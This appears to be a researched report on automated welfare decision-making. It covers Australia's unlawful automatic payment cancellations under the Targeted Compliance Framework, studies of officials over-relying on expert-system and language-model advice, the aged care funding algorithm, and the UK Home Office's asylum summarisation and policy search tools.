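The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for its policy. Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. Private employment companies, known as providers, set most people's requirements and record failures to meet them.

A person who misses an appointment or a job-search target without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia interviews the person and decides whether they are able to meet their requirements. If so, they enter the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they must go four weeks without payment and reapply.

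The power to cancel is in section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. Until 8 April 2022 it provided that the Secretary of the department "must" impose the penalty if the person had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An amending Act changed "must" to "may". For somebody at the third penalty, slightly simplified, the two versions are:

```
Before 8 April 2022
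  P's payment is cancelled
    if P has persistently failed to meet requirements
    and P has no reasonable excuse for the latest failure

From 8 April 2022
  P's payment is cancelled
    if P has persistently failed to meet requirements
    and P has no reasonable excuse for the latest failure
    and the decision-maker chooses to cancel
```

The added condition is a discretion that only someone with legal authority can exercise. The memorandum that accompanied the bill said that a penalty might have no practical effect or might not be appropriate. Its example was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Even if that person has no excuse for missing the appointment, an officer could decide that four weeks without income would be disproportionate.

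The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that a Services Australia officer instead considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none, they recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. This was lawful under the old wording. After April 2022 the officer's finding no longer settled the case, but the system kept cancelling payments on that basis.

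The Ombudsman also found that the officers never considered whether to cancel. The Dutch officers who cut benefits without weighing the claimant's circumstances could still edit a draft letter before it went out. The Australian system had no stage like this between recording the failure and stopping the money. An officer who thought the penalty too harsh would presumably have had to leave the failure unrecorded or accept an excuse they did not believe.

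Another section of the Act allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, so automation was not in itself the legal fault. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and these cases did not raise the question because neither a person nor a program had weighed anything. In its guidance, the Ombudsman advises agencies to get outside legal advice before automating a discretion.

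### How many people

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Some outlets give a figure ten times as high, such as the 9,642 people reported in IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The Ombudsman's first report prints "964" with a superscript footnote number 2, which the outlets apparently read as a digit.

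Another 45 people had their payments automatically cancelled after the Secretary had decided to pause such cancellations. These cancellations were made under a different provision, section 42AM, which covers people who do not get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. DEWR paused that provision on 24 September 2024.

These cancellations affected far fewer people than Robodebt did, but each one was severe. JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, started at $715.10 a fortnight in 2025, which was below the estimated poverty line. At that rate, a cancellation cost a person at least $1,430. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, which an officer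 with discretion might have considered.

### A question that got the wrong answer

Nobody worked out how the amendment would affect the software before it reached Parliament. DEWR's policy team wanted the law to fit existing practice better and expected no change to processes. The team assumed that the department's lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions".

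Services Australia, which had to apply the rule, came close to preventing the mistake. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill and described the change from "must" to "may" as adding flexibility. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. In an email about the meeting, DEWR repeated that the bill supported existing processes and recorded that Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The bill went to Parliament a month later.

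DEWR did consult the operators, though late and in a hurry. The operators raised the right question but accepted an answer about what DEWR intended, when they needed to know what the new wording required. The memorandum gave that intention some support, since it said the bill was not expected to change processes. But it also described a broad freedom not to penalise, and the agencies could not disregard that freedom in the Act just because they had not planned for it.

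Other departments that reviewed the bill had even less chance of noticing the problem. Unless DEWR told them about the automatic cancellation, they saw only a sentence that gave officials more choice. The Dutch research on tax and immigration systems had found little contact between the people who draft laws and the people who program them. In Australia, the two agencies did exchange emails about the word that mattered, but still didn't catch the problem.

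### Checks against the wrong standard

Before each release, DEWR tested its software against "business rules", the department's own statement of how the system should behave. Nobody had changed those rules in 2022, so software that matched them would pass. Services Australia's quality system checked whether legislation and policy supported decisions, but the agency assumed that they supported the automatic cancellations. Its agreement with DEWR required it only to supply case studies when DEWR requested them.

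Between 2020 and 2024 DEWR found several coding errors in the framework, mostly through its own technical and assurance work. Two of them had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long. The repairs for those two introduced a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. A fourth had moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete. Staff could find these errors by comparing what the system did with what the department intended. The same comparison showed nothing wrong with the cancellations, because they matched what the department intended.

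The Ombudsman's guidance recommends testing an automated system from the legislation upwards each time an agency modifies it, and continuing to monitor it afterwards. Testing after modifications would not have been enough here, because Parliament changed the law and the agencies left the system alone. Citron's proposal to rerun test cases whenever policy changes would have prompted a test at the right time, but somebody would still have had to notice that the expected result for a person with no excuse had changed from "cancel" to "refer to an officer".

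The amending Act also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy in online employment services. More than three years later, the Secretary had still not issued it. DEWR had drafted a framework and consulted on it, but postponed it after the Robodebt report to wait for wider reforms to automated decision-making. The Ombudsman thought the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error. That is plausible but uncertain, because DEWR believed many of them were already in place, and its existing checks had missed the problem.

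### Ten months to stop

The mistake went unnoticed for about 17 months. Outside lawyers raised it in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to seek formal advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, and the lawyers finalised their advice in September 2024.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but concluded that it knew enough by March 2024 to act immediately. By continuing to cancel payments, the department had left job seekers to bear the risk that its decisions were unlawful. A pause would have meant making some payments the government might lawfully have withheld, while continuing took four weeks' income from people who had little else. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about a third came after the lawyers'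 first warning.

DEWR did not publicly announce the pause. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024, and the Secretary explained the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025. According to the Ombudsman's second report, Services Australia was still sending letters that month warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

### Unlawful at launch and unlawful by amendment

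Before Robodebt launched, a lawyer could have found the fault by comparing its method with the Social Security Act, and the government's own advisers did, but officials mishandled their advice. The same comparison in 2018 would have found no fault in the cancellation rule, because the code and the statute then agreed. Finding the later mismatch required comparing them again in 2022, after the rule had worked lawfully for years and staff had grown used to it.

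The people affected could also detect Robodebt's error more easily. Someone with old payslips could show that a debt was false. A person who lost a payment in 2023 had received an outcome that an officer might lawfully have chosen, and could not tell that nobody had made the choice. The Ombudsman also found that Services Australia's penalty letters gave too little explanation. Counting wrong amounts, as Centrelink did to compare Edge with the mainframe, would not have revealed this fault either.

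A cancellation is also harder to put right than a debt based on averages, which the government could reduce to zero. For cancellations, DEWR tried to work out, up to three years later, what an officer would have decided. It compensated people only if it concluded that a lawful decision would have left their payment in place.

By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, about two thirds of those affected, so by its own assessment the missing step would have changed the result in most cases. By that date 604 people had received $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445, or close to four weeks' benefit. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because it made people gather old evidence to fix the agencies' mistake.

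The second report also shows why adding an officer's decision may not be enough. The officer has to know a person's circumstances to weigh them, and the providers' records were often minimal and generic. If the record omits an illness, an officer with full discretion may still cancel the person's payment. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia based 61 per cent of its findings that a person could not meet their requirements on information the person had only just disclosed. The outcome depended heavily on how well people could describe private difficulties to an official they had never met.

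### The restart in late 2026

A Deloitte review completed in June 2025 had found much wider problems. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and it reported that DEWR could not consistently reconcile the system's compliance actions with the law. In 2025 DEWR extended the pause to the other reductions and cancellations.

Section 42AF(2) remains paused. DEWR's Secretary wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) that it would resume only with human decision-making in place, probably in the first quarter of 2027. By then the government had announced $44 million for repairs to the framework, and The Point (2026) reported that most of it would pay for human decision-makers. DEWR and Services Australia have agreed on a protocol for who must consult whom when they prepare legislation.

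According to DEWR, two other parts of the framework restarted on 26 October 2026: suspensions for refusing work, and section 42AM cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks. The cancellations operate on a far larger scale than the rule that Parliament changed in 2022. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 of them in a single year before the pause.

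The code for that provision also had an error. By law, the four weeks start when the person is notified, but the system counted from the missed requirement, so people got about two days less. Carney cites an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, that this put about 310,000 people at risk of wrongful cancellation. Colorado's letters gave a deadline that was miscounted in much the same way.

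DEWR said that "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training accompanied the restart (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Groups on the department's advisory panel, including the Antipoverty Centre, replied that DEWR had not shown how the new process would prevent unlawful decisions. In October, DEWR also began inviting people to claim compensation, using its records to identify those most likely to qualify. It had consulted the public on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework in September and was still considering the responses when the cancellations resumed.

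## What reliance on advice does to officers' judgement and skill

The Australian government is paying for human decision-makers in its compliance framework because the law now requires a judgement that the program never made. This helps only if officers who use a system every day still think for themselves and know enough to disagree with it. Critics who doubt this speak of deskilling, a word they use for three different things: officers may accept wrong advice, they may forget rules that a system applies for them, or their agency may replace them with less skilled staff who depend on the system.

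The evidence is strongest on over-reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong and the officer could have known that it was wrong. An experiment lasting an hour can show this, and researchers have run many of them. Showing that people forget skills takes repeated tests over months or years, and detecting a change in posts means looking at an agency's staffing. Researchers have done very few of these longer studies.

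### Wrong advice from expert systems

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, tested whether the supposed source of advice changes how people see it. Their 84 participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. Designers show officers the rules to let them check the reasoning, but an officer who thinks a case is easy has less reason to check.

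For *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), Jaap Dijkstra then gave 71 people incorrect advice, and 36 of them agreed with it every time. Those 36 reported less mental effort than the others, remembered less afterwards and rated the cases as easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the system and hardly studied its advice. This fits a theory of persuasion in which people weigh an argument if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the adviser's apparent expertise.

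The participants sorted themselves into the two groups by how they answered, so the experiment cannot show that low effort caused the agreement. People who found the advice plausible may have seen no reason to think further. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites the experiment as evidence that people prefer a computer's advice even after they see it err. But participants who barely read the advice may never have noticed an error. If so, a general warning that the system makes mistakes would help them little unless it also got them to read the advice more closely.

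Dijkstra also gave lawyers incorrect advice in experiments that continued until 2001. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, de Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) looked at how a system with no fault in its rules or reasoning can still lead to wrong decisions. They used earlier studies to list five possible causes, all involving the interaction between user and program, and tried the list in a small case study of income support in a Dutch municipality. An agency can use the list to decide where to look for errors, but not to estimate how often they occur. The officers in Groothuis's study who cut benefits without weighing the circumstances made an error of this general kind, since the program left that step to them.

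Public officials do not seem to trust computers more than they trust people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants, then 904, then 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. In all three experiments, they followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. Participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants in the third were not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more careful.

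This result differs from Dijkstra's, but the two studies asked different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice, and their comparison would show no difference if people accepted too much bad advice from both equally.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot with planted mistakes

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment with language model advice, because it measured both what people did when the advice was wrong and what they knew without it. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, based on mistakes that auditors commonly find in real cases. One question was whether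 a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability.

A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. Language models wrote the suggestions, and the researchers checked them and chose how many would be wrong for each caseworker, from none to 21. Caseworkers got 57 per cent right with the worst chatbots, which were 53 to 73 per cent accurate, and 76 per cent right with the best, which were at least 96 per cent accurate.

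On average, then, the advice helped. To see what a wrong suggestion does, Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received one. They graded difficulty by how well the control group had done:

| Questions | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
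| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

The easy questions are the clearest test of over-reliance, because three quarters of caseworkers answered them correctly without advice. When shown a wrong suggestion, fewer than a third answered correctly. On the hard questions, the control group did about as well as guessing, so caseworkers who followed bad advice knew little that could have led them to reject it.

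The table also gives a rough estimate of how often a chatbot must be right to do more good than harm. On an easy question, a right suggestion adds about 10 percentage points and a wrong one takes away about 45, so the chatbot must be right more than about 81 per cent of the time. On a hard question, the threshold is about 17 per cent. These figures are approximate because there were only four easy questions, but the difference is large. An agency that gives officers a chatbot for everything risks new mistakes in routine work they already do well. Keeping it for unfamiliar questions is much less risky, but officers must then recognise which kind of question they have.

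Caseworkers also ignored good advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Years of experience were only weakly related to scores. Caseworkers reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and how often they agreed with a chatbot did not differ significantly between good and bad ones. Their opinion of a chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). So the same people relied too much on bad chatbots and too little on good ones, because they could not tell them apart.

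The experiment differed from office work in ways that could have biased the results in either direction. The caseworkers did not have to write their own questions to the chatbot, and the researchers had picked its clearest answers. But the caseworkers could not look anything up, and 37 per cent failed a demanding attention check. The researchers kept these people in the main results, reasoning that caseworkers are often distracted at work too. The real chatbot that inspired the study got 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right and 76 per cent of a sample of open-ended ones. Newer models will do better, but the findings about caseworkers do not depend on how accurate the 2025 model was, because the researchers set the accuracy artificially.

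### Citations and favourable opinions

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should quote the policy it relies on, so that a motivated caseworker can check the chatbot's answer. Most government tools with retrieval already give citations. However, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which describes an experiment with 46 physicians, suggests that citations can backfire. It reports that the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's advice. When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer about 65 per cent of the time.

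That average combines two very different rates. The physicians resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time when it had one. They also accepted correct advice more often when it had a citation, 77 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent. The citations may not account for the whole difference, because the advice that had them may have been more plausible in other ways. And these were physicians answering medical questions, so benefits officers may respond differently. But the finding resembles Dijkstra's result with if-then rules, in that people seem to have treated material meant for checking the advice partly as a reason to believe it.

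An agency also cannot rely on staff ratings, or on a comparison with past work, to tell whether a tool helps. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to build a language model system for the adjudicators who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator has to send further questions to one or both of them. The system suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit. In a randomised trial on past cases, adjudicators rated the system highly, and their work with it was better than the historical record. But adjudicators who worked without it in the same test environment did just as well and as fast.

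The trial included no deliberately wrong suggestions, so it did not measure the rate of over-reliance. There were signs that the system made adjudicators' work more alike. That is welcome if the suggestions are sound, but if the system tends to leave out a line of questioning, more adjudicators will leave it out too.

### Knowledge that officers stop using

Hardly anyone has measured whether officers forget the law once a system applies it for them. The evaluations of the Australian and Dutch expert systems covered costs, delays, appeals and errors in files. They did not compare how well the same officers could apply the law unaided before the system arrived and some years later. Lost knowledge could explain long-standing mistakes, such as the age pension error that Services Australia staff failed to notice, but the staff may equally have never learned to calculate a pension or had no reason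 to try.

A proper test would have officers decide a set of cases unaided before the system arrived and every year afterwards, and would do the same in an office without the system. It would also have to track staff turnover, because if experienced officers retire and their successors learn only how to use the system, the office loses knowledge even though no individual has forgotten anything. And because benefit law keeps changing, the researchers would need to distinguish officers who have forgotten a rule from those who remember an old version of it.

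The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

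The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change was quick. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without the software may have differed between the two periods. Officers also use a different kind of skill. A doctor has to spot a growth on a moving image within seconds, whereas an officer who has forgotten a rule can look it up, provided they realise that one exists.

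New staff may be more at risk than experienced ones. Magesh and colleagues mention a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. In Colorado, they found that many adjudicators had built up their own collections of questions over the years, and that inexperienced ones took a long time to learn what to ask. The researchers hoped that drafted questions would bring new adjudicators up to standard sooner. The drafts may well do that, but those adjudicators might then never learn to notice when a draft has missed something. A trial that only scores their work with the system would not detect this gap.

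### From officers to system designers

Changes in officials' jobs are easier to document. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large Dutch agencies that handle thousands of similar cases. It starts from political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what each one gets. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer guides or makes most of the decisions. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the important staff are the people who design it.

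Student grants went through all three stages. Officials once decided individually whether a student was gifted and poor enough for a grant. They often knew the students and sometimes telephoned to find out how one was getting on. They could also be arbitrary. Some gave girls less than boys because a girl could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused money to students he had seen arrive by car.

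The agency brought in its first computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Each automated step required standard input from the step before it. To print decisions from templates, for example, the agency had to sort cases into fixed categories, and those categories determined what information officials collected. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had decided grants. Students got a decision from a person only if they formally objected.

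The clerks found the work monotonous, and students complained about the service. By around 2002 the clerks were disappearing too, because students were entering their own data. The agency still needed designers, managers, help desk staff and lawyers to deal with objections. Officials still exercised judgement, but mainly in the small objections department. Bovens and Zouridis do not discuss how anyone would learn that work without ordinary cases to practise on.

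Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who turn the law into software. These designers choose definitions, decide what vague terms will mean and link one agency's data to another's. For student travel expenses, they coded one reading of the rules, which an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis saw the shift as a problem of democratic control, because parliaments and courts had spent a century learning to restrain officials who deal with the public but had few ways to hold system designers to account. Colorado's incorrect benefit rules, which came to light a few years later, are a good example of this problem.

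Bovens and Zouridis overrated the quality of automated decisions. They wrote that legal quality rises strongly when an expert system fully supports a decision, but they cited Groothuis and Svensson, who studied 30 files from one municipality. That sample cannot support so general a claim. The student grants case also does not show that computers alone removed the officials' discretion, because Parliament rewrote the law in 1986 to leave little of it. Bovens and Zouridis argue that using computers leads to more detailed rules and vice versa, which fits the dates but is hard to test on a single agency.

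### The case for less specialised staff

Moving work to less specialised staff does not always make decisions worse. Nolan reported in *AI Magazine* on DISXPERT, a rule-based American system for vocational rehabilitation, which helps people with disabilities into work. Paraprofessionals, who lack a specialist's full training, made more accurate assessments with DISXPERT than specialists did by hand. If that result is sound, an agency could use lower-grade staff and serve claimants better.

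But the comparison changes both the training of the staff and the presence of the system. Specialists with the system might have been even more accurate, in which case their training would still be worth something after automation. Accuracy on the cases a system covers also does not show what paraprofessionals do with cases it does not cover or with outdated rules. The Dutch social assistance officers made most of their errors in those situations.

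Dayal and Johnson made a similar case by drawing a comparison with calculators and spreadsheets. They accepted that spreadsheets may have deskilled some accountants, but thought the loss was worth it because non-accountants could now do work they could not do before. They argued that people rightly trust these tools because correct inputs generally give correct results.

The comparison is fair for the arithmetic in a benefit claim. It is weaker for the rest of the claim, because some of what an officer enters is a judgement, such as whether someone has a reasonable excuse, and knowing the surrounding law helps in making it. A calculator also never needs updating, because the rules of arithmetic don't change as benefit rules do. For a language model, the comparison fails on its main point, since a correct and complete question can still produce a wrong answer. The caseworkers in Los Angeles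 therefore needed to check the chatbot's answers, although they could safely have trusted a calculator's.

### Assessors who may not change the result

Australia's aged care system restricts skilled staff's use of their judgement more than most. Since November 2025, trained assessors who visit older people at home have entered their findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns each person to one of eight levels of funding for continuing support at home. According to HelloCare (2025), the health department insists that this process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence.

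*FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, shows that assessors may override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care instead of continuing home support. They are not allowed to change the level of continuing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The software still has an override button and prompts for a reason, but the department told assessors not to use it to change the level and said it would monitor how often they did. A separate official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. Since the department reads the law as requiring the level the algorithm sets, the delegate has no more choice than the Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s had in practice.

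The change surprised many assessors because, according to HelloCare, official guidance in May 2025 had told them they could accept or adjust the tool's results. Yet a Senate inquiry heard that in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget the government had decided to remove the override. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* describes Senator David Pocock asking officials at the hearing what the assessors were then for. The department answered in its talking points that assessors use clinical judgement when they gather the information, including when they choose among 11 validated tests. That does take skill, but if the questions miss something that matters about a person, an assessor who notices it cannot act on it.

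The department defended the algorithm by pointing out that it rests on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial. The department's own papers include an independent review of that trial by the consultancy Taylor Fry, but the review gives less support than this implies. Taylor Fry judged whether the data were fit for building a system to run alongside human funding decisions. It said that the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker was important to its opinion, and that it had not examined whether the system would work well enough to do without one.

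The argument for limiting overrides is that assessors differ from one another, and that the caseworkers in Los Angeles did worse than they could have because they rejected good advice. This argument depends on the algorithm being more accurate than the assessors who disagree with it, which the government has not shown. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the tool and reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

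The Ombudsman also said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model", because outside experts could examine it. The official also acknowledged that the published rules contained only two of the algorithm's three layers. They left out the statistical formulas that adjust for complicating factors, so an assessor with the published rules could not work out why a client had received a particular level. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outsiders could use the new material to reproduce a result.

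The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, though not overrule the result. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts in the sector regard this as a workaround. An assessor can now correct a real mistake, but one who thinks the level is too low may also be tempted to change the answers until it rises, much as Colorado's county workers typed in false facts to get round wrong rules. The records would then be less accurate and would mislead anyone who used them to check or improve the algorithm.

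The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation. The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override, but Aged Care Insite reports that the bill has stalled. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation. The government instead plans to offer reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm is due to report in the first half of that year.

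## Language model assistants for officials: what pilots have measured

The researchers in the Los Angeles experiment could measure reliance on wrong advice because they had decided which suggestions would be wrong. An office that tries out a language model on live cases rarely knows the right answers, so it usually reports what is easier to measure, such as minutes saved, how often staff used the tool and whether they liked it.

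### Two tools for asylum officers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has two language model tools for the officers who decide asylum claims. In Asylum Policy Search, an officer types a question about the claimant's country into a chat window, and the tool retrieves relevant passages from the ministry's country policy notes and summarises them with references. Asylum Case Summarisation produces a short summary of the claimant's interview transcript, which can run to more than 50 pages. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, so the error rates below may be higher than a newer model's.

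Neither tool recommends a decision. Officers must open the full policy note before relying on a search result. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, added in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, that officers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that no rule makes officers check the tools' output against the source. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, which campaigns to have both tools suspended. Norris's statement and this objection can both be true, because an officer can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

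Suppose a man mentions late in a long interview that the police came for his brother, and the summary leaves this out. An officer who reads the transcript carefully will find it, but one who starts from the summary and skims the transcript for the points it raises may miss it, since nothing in the summary shows that something was left out. The pilot summaries also had no page references, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple, so officers had to search the transcript to check a sentence.

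The Country Policy and Information Team, which writes the policy notes, helped test the search tool, and officers can report mistakes in its answers to a dedicated inbox. The summaries have fewer safeguards. Illingworth (2026) explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary, and that the ministry does not tell them a tool wrote one.

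### Twenty-three minutes a transcript

The Home Office evaluated both tools itself and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The summarisation pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024. In the first, 60 officers used the tool, and in the second, 45 did, with a comparison group of 15 others each time. The search pilot ran from October to December 2024 with 50 users and a comparison group of 30. Norris told Parliament that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods.

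The ministry chose units because they were available, and officers in them logged their own time on each case. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less on a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Policy Search saved 37 minutes a case, 12 of them before the interview and 25 while the officer wrote the decision.

The summarisation figure of 23 minutes also leaves out the time specialists spent reading the summaries. They read every summary before an officer saw it and rejected 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went back to the ordinary process, and if their interviews were longer or more confused than most, the officers with summaries also had easier transcripts to read.

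Sam Illingworth objects that officers save the time by reading less of the transcript, which they are supposed to read in full. The objection is fair for an officer new to the case. But the ministry meant the summaries partly to help officers pick a case up again, and an officer who conducted the interview may need only a reminder. Many officers decide cases in which they conducted the interview. *An inspection of asylum casework*, which the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration carried out between June and December 2025, surveyed 252 officers, and 73 per cent said that their unit always or often had the same officer interview and decide. The ministry did not report the time savings separately for officers who already knew the case and those who did not.

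### The quality of asylum decisions

This evaluation went further than most because reviewers re-examined a sample of the decisions, using Calibre, the ministry's system for scoring casework. They found a similar proportion of sound decisions with and without each tool, and linked none of the failures to the summaries. The ministry concluded that the tools had not affected quality.

The summarisation pilot was too small to rule out a moderate fall in decision quality. The ministry did not publish how many decisions the reviewers sampled, but officers logged only 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Roughly half of asylum decisions met the ministry's quality standard at the time. At that rate, a gap of about 11 percentage points between the two groups could have been due to chance, even if the reviewers had scored every logged case.

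The scores are also unreliable. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated from Calibre records that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory, while the ministry calculated 62 per cent. In routine sampling, only 6 per cent of decisions were rated as having the wrong outcome. But when a central team checked 47 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025, it judged that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. A comparison based on scores like these could detect only a large effect.

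The officers surveyed were mostly favourable, but few responded. Only 26 of the first 60 users of the summaries answered the first survey, and the ministry discarded the second because it drew only six replies. In the first survey, 77 per cent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly and 42 per cent said they contained the right amount of information. The search tool's survey had a higher response rate, with 39 of 50 users replying. Of these, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately, though only 54 per cent said they would go on using it.

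The ministry interviewed 21 officers across the two pilots to look for over-reliance, and those who used the summaries said the tool had not influenced their decisions. Their answers are weak evidence, because the caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones, and an officer who misses a fact because a summary left it out has no way of knowing.

The inspectors' survey found less favourable results in ordinary offices. By July 2025 every unit had Policy Search, but only 38 per cent of the officers had used it. Among those who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 52 per cent agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant and 15 per cent disagreed. Forty per cent agreed that the tools made them more productive and 28 per cent disagreed. Some of these answers concern other products, since 15 per cent of the officers had used AI tools besides the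 two from the ministry. The inspectors also found that officers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, and an evaluation of the approved tools does not cover this use.

### Summaries after the rollout

Officers everywhere began using Case Summarisation on 27 April 2026. Specialists no longer read each summary first. They check a sample afterwards, and Open Rights Group obtained the results through freedom of information requests and letters from ministers. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) and Illingworth give the figures:

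| Check | Summaries read | Failed | Grounds for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | all | 9% | inaccurate, or information missing |
| First review, April–July 2026 | 203 | 45 (22%) | not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for consistency |
| Second review, same period | 56 | 30 (54%) | not published |

The second review covers summaries that failed the first review or that a reviewer flagged. If its result is final, about 15 per cent of the 203 summaries were unfit for use.

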